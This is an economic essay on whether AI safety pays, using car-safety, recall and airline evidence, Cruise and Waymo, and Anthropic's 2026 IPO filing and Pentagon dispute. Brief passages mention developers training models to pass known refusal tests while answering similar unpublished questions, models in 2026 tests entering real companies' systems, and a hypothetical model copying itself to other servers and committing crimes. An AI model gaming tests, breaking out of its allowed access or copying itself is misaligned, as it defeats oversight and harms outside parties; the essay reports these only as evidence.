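20 / 1,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $200 a year,

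or about $2,000 over ten years, before any discount for the future. That is at the low end of what the keenest buyers paid. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that once people understood and trusted a device that protected them, many paid a good price for it.

### Crash ratings and building to the test

Star ratings let buyers judge a car's safety, which they can't see for themselves in the showroom. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets car safety standards, has run a crash-rating programme since 1979. It added the five-star scale in 1993, according to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*. In AI oversight terms, a crash rating is proof for outsiders. Unlike most AI audits, crash ratings use the same test for every car of the same class, and anyone can look up the results.

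Carmakers redesign cars to get better ratings, sometimes changing little beyond the part being tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Makers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating on the passenger's side. The institute soon began rating the passenger's side too.

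The legal test for airbags had a deadlier effect. The federal standard required the bag to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a belt. To stop him in time, manufacturers made bags that inflated with great force. By June 1998, Mercatus Center reports, these bags had killed 105 people, including 61 children and 40 drivers, some of whom were small adults sitting close to the wheel. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 3,148 lives over the same period. Ford's engineers had seen the danger to children in their tests in 1969. When NHTSA allowed a different test in 1997, manufacturers made the bags less powerful, and early data suggested that deaths of short women in minor crashes almost disappeared.

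AI developers face the same temptation to fix only what the test measures. A company can train a model to refuse the harmful questions in a well-known set while it still answers similar unpublished ones. In both car examples, testers found the gap and changed the test, which suggests a remedy for AI testing too.

### What the standards cost and saved

NHTSA's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates the total costs and benefits of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards from 1968 to 2019. It counts all safety technology linked to the standards beyond what every car already had in 1965, whether manufacturers added it by choice or because the law required it. All amounts are in 2019 dollars.

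| Average passenger car | Added voluntarily | Added because of the standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 model | $258 | $94 | $352 |
| 1990 model | $352 | $559 | $912 |
| 2019 model | $823 | $1,604 | $2,428 |

Over the 52 years, the technology and the fuel needed to carry its weight cost about $1.05 trillion. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the technology prevented more than 860,000 deaths, about 40,000 of them in 2019. That is roughly $1.2 million per death prevented, without counting the 49 million injuries it also prevented. In 2019 the benefits were five times the costs when counting only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, and 23 times the costs when also counting the value people place on life and health.

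Most of these benefits came from seat belts, which are cheap. An earlier NHTSA study, summarised in Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, credited belts with more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (Levitt and Porter, 2001) estimates that saving a life costs about $30,000 with belts and $1.6 million with airbags. Demand is an unreliable guide to which safety measures work best. Buyers in the 1990s would pay thousands of dollars for an airbag, but for decades most people wouldn't fasten a seat belt, which protected them more and cost far less.

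Simons and colleagues attribute 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits to the standards, and the rest to voluntary action. If 30% of new cars had a technology just before NHTSA proposed to require it, they count 30% as voluntary from then on, and attribute the other 70% to the law once every car has it. This credits the law with any cars that would have had the technology anyway. If Mannering and Winston are right about airbags, the law mainly sped up an adoption that the market would have brought about. The rule can also credit the law with too little, because a carmaker that expects regulation may add a technology before NHTSA proposes anything, and that would count as voluntary.

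NHTSA is also judging its own work, and its totals are estimates. Jensen, a journalist writing for FairWarning, explains that the police record people who die in crashes, but nobody records the people who would have died without a belt. According to Science Serving Society, a website that disputes the official case for airbags, the airbag mandate rested on a forecast of 12,100 deaths prevented, yet the number of people killed in front seats barely changed between 1994 and 2002, while the share of drivers with airbags rose from 13% to 60%. This comparison doesn't account for any growth in driving, so it can't show that airbags failed, but it is a fair reason to distrust the forecast. Even if NHTSA overestimated the lives saved several times over, the standards would still have been worthwhile, because their estimated benefits are so far above their costs.

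### Whether safer cars make people drive worse

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more basic objection in 1975. Drivers whose cars protect them better may drive faster, because doing so is less dangerous for them. Some or all of the benefit would then disappear, and people outside the car could end up worse off.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the argument in two equations. Leaving out other influences, they are:

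chance of an accident causing injury = β₁ × airbag + β₂ × speed

speed = β₃ × airbag

Here "airbag" is 1 if the car has one and 0 if it doesn't. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a total effect of β₁ + β₂β₃. The first term is the airbag's effect at a given speed, and the second is the offsetting effect of drivers going faster. Suppose airbags alone would prevent 20 injuries a year among 10,000 drivers. If those drivers go 4 miles an hour faster, and each extra mile an hour causes 3 more injuries a year, the added speed causes 12 injuries and the net reduction is 8.

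Researchers followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with anti-lock brakes. Careful drivers were more likely to choose both devices. The same selection effect distorts surveys of AI governance, but here the researchers could observe it. After adjusting for it, they found that neither device had a clear effect on accidents or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker journeys.

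That conclusion is shaky for airbags. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and fewer than a third of the cars had airbags even in the last year. Cars with airbags would have been in perhaps four of those accidents. Early engineering estimates predicted that airbags would prevent a fifth of injuries, which here would be about one, and the study would have had little chance of detecting that. It is better evidence about anti-lock brakes, which should prevent collisions, because the sample included more than 600 collisions. But the study had no data on how fast people drove, so the explanation is an inference.

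Other research on offsetting behaviour is mixed. *Nanny State* (1996), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports a study by Steven Peterson and colleagues in which cars with airbags had more injury and collision claims than cars without. The same article cites an estimate that airbags reduce deaths in head-on crashes by 24% compared with belts alone. Winston and colleagues say that most earlier tests found some offsetting behaviour, but they also cite two critics who consider the idea refuted. A review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, concludes that changes in behaviour sometimes offset safety measures. That seems about right, since many drivers forget they are wearing belts, and it is hard to see how they could have cancelled out most of the benefit.

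### Do brakes let cars go faster?

People who sell AI governance often say that cars have brakes so that they can go fast. As engineering, this is correct. A driver who can see a distance d ahead, and whose brakes slow the car at a rate a, can stop in time from any speed up to

v = √(2ad),

ignoring the time it takes to react. If the driver can see 50 metres ahead and the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Brakes twice as strong raise the limit to 102.

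The driver can use the stronger brakes to stop sooner or to travel faster, but can't get the full benefit of both. The difference matters a great deal to someone who steps into the road 20 metres ahead:

| | Weak brakes, 72 km/h | Strong brakes, 72 km/h | Strong brakes, 102 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 50 m | 25 m | 50 m |
| Speed on reaching the pedestrian | 56 km/h | 32 km/h | 79 km/h |

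In the last column, the driver can stop for an obstacle 50 metres away just as well as before and gets home sooner, but the pedestrian is much worse off than with the weak brakes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich that tested how drivers use better brakes. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking and help the driver steer. The brakes had performed very well on test tracks, but they made no overall difference to the number of crashes in the taxis. The two groups did have different kinds of crash.

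The researchers had predicted this result from the theory that drivers accept a certain level of risk and adjust their driving to keep it constant. The result fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Some drivers may not know how to use the brakes or may not press them hard enough. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women who drove cars without them, but the gap closed among those who knew most about how the brakes worked. Taxi drivers are also paid by the journey, so they have more reason than most people to drive faster when they have better brakes. Pedestrians have done better overall than the example above suggests. American crash records link anti-lock brakes to fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, though also to more cars running off the road.

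For an AI company, the analogy is a reasonable argument for quality checks. A retailer that can detect a faulty agent within minutes and switch it off can launch more agents. It might also launch agents it once would have thought too risky, and then its customers would be no safer than before. Vendors who promise both more launches and fewer incidents assume that firms will use only part of the safety improvement to launch more or riskier agents.

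The brakes analogy fits restraint badly. Good brakes let a driver go faster, but pressing them slows the car. Likewise, a company that withholds a model for three months reaches the market later than a rival that doesn't.

The comparison with driving also hides who is taking the risk. A driver who trusts the brakes too much may die in a crash, which is a strong incentive to be careful. Most of the executives who decide how fast to release an AI model are setting the risk for other people and face no comparable danger themselves from its misuse.

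### How far the comparison with AI goes

Belts and airbags protect people inside the car, so they resemble quality checks more than protection of third parties. The history of that kind of safety is moderately encouraging, because buyers did come to pay for airbags once they had information from real crashes instead of promises. Customers may likewise be more willing to pay an AI supplier with a good record in a few years than they are today. But early on, Ford and GM each offered a useful device before most people wanted it, and neither gained a clear advantage.

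Measures that protect strangers have worse prospects. It took laws and decades of persuasion to get people to wear a belt that might save their own lives, so there is little reason to expect them to pay more for an AI model that is less likely to help someone attack a hospital.

A crash rating also stays valid until the car's design changes, and it applies to every car of that design because they are nearly identical. An AI company can change a model overnight without changing its name, so last month's test results may be for a product that no longer exists. The same model may also be harmless as a writing assistant and dangerous with access to a payment system, while a car performs much the same in a crash whoever owns it.

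Road deaths are also easy to count. American police recorded nearly 2.1 million between 1968 and 2015, enough for researchers to work out the effects of seat belts, airbags and stronger doors. Outside a few products such as self-driving cars, nobody files a police report when an AI system contributes to an injury, and many AI harms, such as a bad loan decision, leave no visible damage. Researchers could not get a useful count of the catastrophes that worry frontier AI companies most until far too late.

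Cars also changed slowly enough for institutions to catch up. The government spent 15 years arguing about passive restraints, and cars in 1984 were still much like those of 1969. In 2005, years after every new car had two airbags, only about two thirds of the cars on American roads had both. An AI company, by contrast, can send a safety improvement to all its users in a day, but it can send them a dangerous new ability just as quickly. An AI rule that took 15 years to write would arrive many generations of models too late.

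## What accidents cost the companies responsible

A company whose customers won't pay extra for safety may still invest in it to avoid the cost of an accident. This benefit, the expected loss avoided (L), depends on what a serious incident would cost the firm (H). Fines and repair bills are easy to add up. Lost customers and damaged trust may cost more but can take years to show in the accounts, so economists often look at share prices, which react within days.

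### How an event study works

Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, sets out the usual steps:

1. Find the day the news reached investors and call it day 0.
2. Take an earlier period, such as 120 trading days ending shortly before the news, and work out how the company's shares normally move with the market. This gives a formula: expected return = α + β × market return. Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market.
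3. For each day around the event, subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over those days.
5. Average the totals for many similar events, and check whether chance could explain the result.

Suppose a software company worth $10 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and its AI agent leaks customers' files on day 0.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
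|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| 1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.4% | −1.0% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.7% | +0.5% |

The abnormal returns add up to −3.5%, a loss of $350 million. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such a leak from 10% to 4% would save shareholders an expected $21 million a year (0.06 × $350 million).

A single case proves little, however. If the share price normally moves at random by about 2% a day, it typically moves by 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, over three days, so the whole fall could be chance. Averaging the price changes after 25 such leaks would reduce this random movement to about 0.7%.

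The method also measures only the part of a loss that investors didn't expect. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman made this point in a study of recalls for the US Federal Trade Commission's 1984 *Consumer Protection Conference*. If investors see a probability p of an event that would cost the company K, the share price already reflects part of the loss. When the event happens, the company's value falls by only (1 − p) × K. A $100 million loss that investors thought 40% likely would appear as a $60 million fall.

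### Airline crashes

If the market punishes carelessness, the effect should be visible among airlines, because the victims of a crash include customers, crashes are widely reported, and passengers can often choose another airline.

Airlines carry insurance against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against losing passengers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. It found little or no reaction from passengers before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Share prices fell by more than chance would explain, but the loss was "quite small" compared with the accident's total cost to society.

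Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* gives the average loss to shareholders in that research as $4.5 million. If a crash killed 100 people and each life were valued at only $1 million, a tenth of the value used earlier for airbags, that loss would be less than 5% of the value of the lives.

Moses and Savage also estimated that the temporary loss of demand costs an average-sized jet airline about $40 million. This is hard to reconcile with the $4.5 million figure, because an airline saves little money by flying with empty seats. The demand estimate was statistically weak and may be too high, or investors may have underestimated the damage.

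An average for all crashes can hide a penalty for airlines that were at fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes by cause and found that share prices fell significantly when the airline was at fault, but not when it wasn't. They attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to the airline's damaged reputation. This is better evidence that prevention pays, since a penalty encourages care only if careful companies can avoid it. But investors can single out the companies at fault only if they can learn or guess who was to blame, and most AI failures don't get the thorough official investigations that air crashes do.

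Aircraft makers face a similar penalty. Chalk's *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987) found that they lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that lawsuits and regulation explained only part of this loss. Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces and airline safety* also found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

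### Recalls of drugs and cars

Jarrell and Peltzman found much larger penalties for drug companies. They studied 32 recalls between 1974 and 1982, including most of the largest and most dangerous. In the two weeks around the news, the companies lost 6.1% of their value on average, while the direct costs, such as destroying the faulty stock, came to only 0.5% of their value. When a company withdrew the product indefinitely, the average loss was 12.2%.

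In the best-known case, someone poisoned capsules of Tylenol, a Johnson & Johnson painkiller, on shop shelves in 1982. The company's shares fell by 15.9%, a loss of over $1 billion, while its direct costs were about $100 million. Investors evidently expected the company to suffer for a crime it hadn't committed, although tamper-proof packaging might have prevented the poisoning.

Jarrell and Peltzman attributed most of the gap to lost goodwill, and suggested that the penalty might exceed the harm to society. Their main evidence for this was a single company, A. H. Robins, which had sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device implicated in the deaths of some users. Its shares lost around $150 million in value in 1974, while Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that lawsuits would cost it about $38 million in 1974 dollars.

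The lawsuits cost far more. Robins went bankrupt in 1985, and a court later valued the claims at $2.475 billion. Discounted to 1974 at the 10% annual rate that Jarrell and Peltzman used, that sum is about $700 million, nearly five times what shareholders lost when the news broke. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can badly misjudge a new kind of harm.

Gerard Butters, an FTC economist who commented on the study, objected that it had not measured the harm to other people. He also distinguished the cost of a recall from the cost of a defect. If regulators ordered recalls arbitrarily, the penalty would not improve quality. A heavy penalty for announcing a defect may tempt a company to hide it.

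The results for cars have held up less well. Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls by the three big American carmakers cost shareholders about $200 per recalled car, while General Motors later reported spending that works out at about $35 per car. Strangely, bigger recalls didn't cause clearly bigger losses. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the data in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1988). Many recalls were so close together that one could distort the measured effect of another. According to Stephan, they corrected some classifications and kept only the 29 recalls that didn't overlap, which removed most of the effect.

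| Study | Car recalls | Average abnormal return over 11 trading days | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.48% | Yes |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of these | −0.31% | No |
| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.30% | No |

Stephan's sample included only recalls of more than 250,000 cars. If those recalls were independent of each other, the study's margin of error rules out an average loss of more than about 0.4% of a company's market value. That could still be $200 million for a company worth $50 billion, so the result doesn't show that recalls cost nothing. Carmakers also recall cars so often that investors may have already priced in much of the loss. Gao, Xie and colleagues report that studies across industries such as food, toys and electronics have generally found that recalls lower share prices.

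### When a rival has the accident

A careful company can lose value when a careless rival has an accident. Jarrell and Peltzman found that other drug companies lost 1.2% of their value on average around a recall. There were about 50 of these companies, so their total loss was large. Butters estimated that for each dollar of direct cost, shareholders of the company responsible lost about $12 and shareholders of its rivals lost perhaps $25 to $50.

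This makes oversight less useful as a competitive advantage. A careful drug company did better than the company with the recall by about five percentage points, but its own shareholders still lost money, which it could not have prevented by being more careful.

The evidence of spillover is weaker for cars. Jarrell and Peltzman found that GM lost more during its rivals' recalls (1.6%) than during its own (1.0%), which suggests other bad news was affecting the whole industry at the same time. Hoffer and colleagues found no significant effect on competitors.

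### When the victims are strangers

People who live downstream of a leaking factory usually aren't its customers, so they can't punish it by buying elsewhere.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in the value of companies that broke environmental laws with their fines, damages and clean-up costs. The two were about the same size, so lost reputation explains little or none of the fall. By contrast, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* reports that when companies misled investors with false accounts, the loss from damaged reputation was over 7.5 times the legal penalty.

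A company with a legal bill of $10 million would lose roughly $10 million in value if it had polluted a river, and over $85 million if it had falsified its accounts. This is probably because investors and customers avoid a company that might cheat them, but have less to lose from dealing with one that harms other people.

If that holds for AI, H includes a market component when an AI agent overcharges its users, but is little more than the legal bill when a model helps someone attack a stranger. The legal bill also may not match the harm. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution study, found that penalties varied so much that very little of the variation could be explained. A company can't easily budget for prevention when it doesn't know whether the fine will be $100,000 or $10 million.

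Cyberattacks are closer to AI misuse, and their measured cost is also small. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found that listed companies lost about 0.89% of their value after an incident. The loss was highly significant under the usual statistical test, but chance could explain it after a correction to the margin of error. Data breaches and attacks on health companies did more damage than other incidents, while ransomware had no significant effect. The greater damage from data breaches loosely fits the pattern, since breaches expose customers' records.

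### Cruise and Waymo

The clearest case of an AI accident followed by the loss of a business is Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that GM mostly owned. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

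Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video, but didn't point out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had interrupted some of the showings. The firm blamed the omission on bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff.

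Waymo, majority-owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept expanding. By February 2026 it provided about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. In its own analysis of 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, Waymo found 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

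| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| A crash with a pedestrian | October 2023, serious injuries | January 2026, a child near a school, minor injuries |
| What regulators heard | Staff didn't mention the dragging | Waymo says it contacted the federal safety agency the same day |
| What followed | Lost its California permits within weeks | A federal investigation, while the service continued |
| The business | GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024 | Raised $16 billion in February 2026 |

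Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but it kept its permits.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. All three concerned what Cruise had told the authorities, not the crash itself. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing permission to operate was a much greater threat than the fines.

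The comparison between Waymo and Cruise does not establish that safety pays, because the two companies differed in too many ways. Waymo may have had better technology, it was more open with regulators after its crash, and its parent could afford losses for much longer. Any one of these could explain why it survived. Separating their effects would require a company as well funded as Waymo but as guarded with regulators as Cruise, or one as open as Waymo but with only Cruise's funding.

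GM might have stopped funding its self-driving taxis even without the crash. When it did stop, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. An event study of GM's shares wouldn't settle the matter either, because GM withdrew its profit forecast over a strike on the same day that California suspended the permits.

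Still, the case supports the narrower point that hiding a safety problem can put a whole company at risk when its business needs a licence, though most AI models don't need one.

### Accidents with AI models

No published event study appears to have measured what accidents cost the companies that develop AI models. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest. It matches 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to investors, but leaves the link with fines, lawsuits and share prices to future research. The disclosures covered technical failures far more often than harm to society, and seemed to catch up with incidents only where someone could hold the company to account. This pattern would make sense if companies lose little by harming strangers, but they may also have failed to disclose real financial risks.

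The same method can be applied to AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used it to study releases of new models, and *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) used it to study news about what AI agents can do. After one such event in February 2026, investors sold shares in the businesses whose revenue was most directly threatened by AI agents. Investors clearly react to news about AI's capabilities, but nobody has shown how they react to AI failures.

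*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to measure how sensitive each company's shares are to different kinds of AI-risk news. For one kind, the most sensitive shares earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive. But high values of that measure tend to reflect clearer regulation and more attention from policymakers, so the difference in returns is not a penalty for accidents.

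In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests. Nobody has reported that these incidents measurably reduced the developers' sales or share value, but that is weak evidence that they had no effect. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it disclosed its cases, and its sales that year also depended on new models and a dispute with the Pentagon.

Meta and Google are publicly traded, but they are so large that a substantial loss might not show in their share prices. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares move at random by 1.5% a day. Over three days, the random movement would be about 2.6%, or $78 billion, so even a $5 billion loss of business would be far too small to detect.

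The victims in these cases had not bought the models. Trout had described a more extreme version, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major crimes, as an example of an accident that markets do little to prevent. Judging by the evidence from pollution, the developers would lose roughly what courts and regulators made them pay. They might lose more if business customers took an intrusion during a test as a sign that the finished product was unreliable, which is plausible but unmeasured.

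Court penalties for companies that merely use AI have mostly been small. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that Air Canada had to refund $482, plus its legal costs, in a case over its chatbot. A Texas lawyer paid $2,000, and a California law firm paid $31,000 for a document with invented citations. An airline that spent $50,000 a year checking its chatbot would have to prevent more than 100 such refunds a year to break even on refunds alone. Legal fees and bad publicity would lower that number, perhaps by a lot. In surveys, executives report much larger losses from AI, but those are their own estimates.

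Insurance can cover these costs, so that the companies responsible pay mainly through their next premium. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers pay 90% of the money that victims of accidents and other civil wrongs receive.

In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Such exclusions would avoid the moral hazard of insurance, but they would leave victims worse off whenever a company couldn't pay. There are no figures yet on how much a company with good oversight saves on its premium.

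## What frontier AI companies have gained and given up

Insurers can't yet price good oversight, so the best remaining guide to its value is how frontier AI companies behave. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). American law requires a company to warn investors in its prospectus about anything that might seriously hurt its business, so Anthropic had a legal reason to describe how its safety policies could lose it money.

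### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

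This structure makes Anthropic's behaviour harder to interpret. When an ordinary company delays a product, its directors presumably expect the delay to pay off. Anthropic's directors may delay one because they think delaying is right, whether or not it is profitable, and outside shareholders could do little to stop them.

Amodei has told journalists that safety attracts business customers, but Anthropic says in the prospectus's risk factors that it might also drive them away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

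Anthropic also told investors that its positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and enforcement that similar rivals don't face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still plans to keep speaking out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, adds that the company warned that people suing it may use its own statements about the dangers of AI against it.

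These passages are weak evidence about the size of the costs. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later sue, so they include anything that could plausibly happen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the 69,800 words in Anthropic's filing with 15,600 in Meta's. Still, Anthropic admits that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures, which bears directly on the conflict between safety and speed.

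Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" for those. This is the difference between private and social return, and a prospectus necessarily focuses on private return. Anthropic does tell investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, in which case the victims would bear much of the loss.

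### Sales, and what might explain them

Anthropic's sales grew very fast in 2026. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first row is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
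|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | – | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice and a donation-matching programme, so the loss does not show how much safety costs.

The customer figures help a little to separate the effect of safety from that of model quality. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were spending about nine times as much on average.

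Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If the retention figure applied to all of it, customers from that time would account for about $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's $17 billion, or nearly three-quarters. This estimate is rough because the two measures may not cover the same customers or months, but it suggests that most of the growth came from companies that already used Claude and gave it more work. A reputation for safety might persuade a bank to try a supplier, but after a year the bank knows from experience how well the product works. If its staff trust Claude with more tasks because it makes fewer mistakes, quality checks deserve some of the credit and restraint deserves much less.

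The slowdown in the third quarter supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic was still known for safety during those months. If that reputation were the main reason customers bought its models, a weaker model should have mattered less.

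Other things changed too. Some customers apparently worried about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model, and summer may be a slow season. Percentage growth also tends to slow as a company gets bigger. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer, a much smaller drop than the one in its quarterly growth rate, from 144% to 47%.

Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be part of the reason. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and quoted a chief executive who called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential". Some customers may pay more for safety,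 but evidently not enough to free Anthropic from price pressure.

There is also a simpler explanation for Anthropic's success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to an early decision to sell to businesses. A company that made the same decision but cared less about safety might have done just as well.

Even without these rival explanations, one company's success could be weak evidence that safety helps sales. Suppose the leading AI company had a 50% chance of being one that stresses safety if safety made no difference to sales, and a 70% chance if safety helped. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would raise the probability that safety helps from 50% to 58% after seeing such a company in the lead (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). Sales broken down by type of customer would be more informative. If a rival had the better model, and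 games studios left Anthropic while banks and hospitals stayed, safety would be a more convincing explanation.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon is the clearest example of a customer that wanted fewer limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These limits mostly protect people who aren't Anthropic's customers. The dates below come mainly from Nolan and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

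| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tells his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| Late February | President Trump says he has directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a significant supply-chain risk |
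| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal district court rules that the government retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion of Claude, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of that appeals court to rehear the case |

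The August and September rulings can both stand because the government had made parallel designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. The September case depended on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for considering continued use of Claude a security risk.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court may well agree to hear the case. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the government's favor.

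The direct loss seems small for a company of Anthropic's size. The contract the Pentagon announced with Anthropic in July 2025 had a maximum value of $200 million, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned about $184 million a day. The bigger danger was losing other customers, particularly defence contractors, whose use of Claude the department also treated as a risk.

Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so any such losses were small compared with the growth from other sources. They could still have been large in dollars. If the dispute had cost Anthropic 5% of its sales that spring, it would have lost about $600 million, and revenue would still have grown by 144%. Some customers may also have chosen Anthropic because it refused. The totals combine any gains and losses, so they can't show which were larger.

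The refusal may matter more as an example to other companies. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A startup that depended on defence work could not survive what Anthropic has survived so far, so its founders might accept any lawful use of their technology without being threatened.

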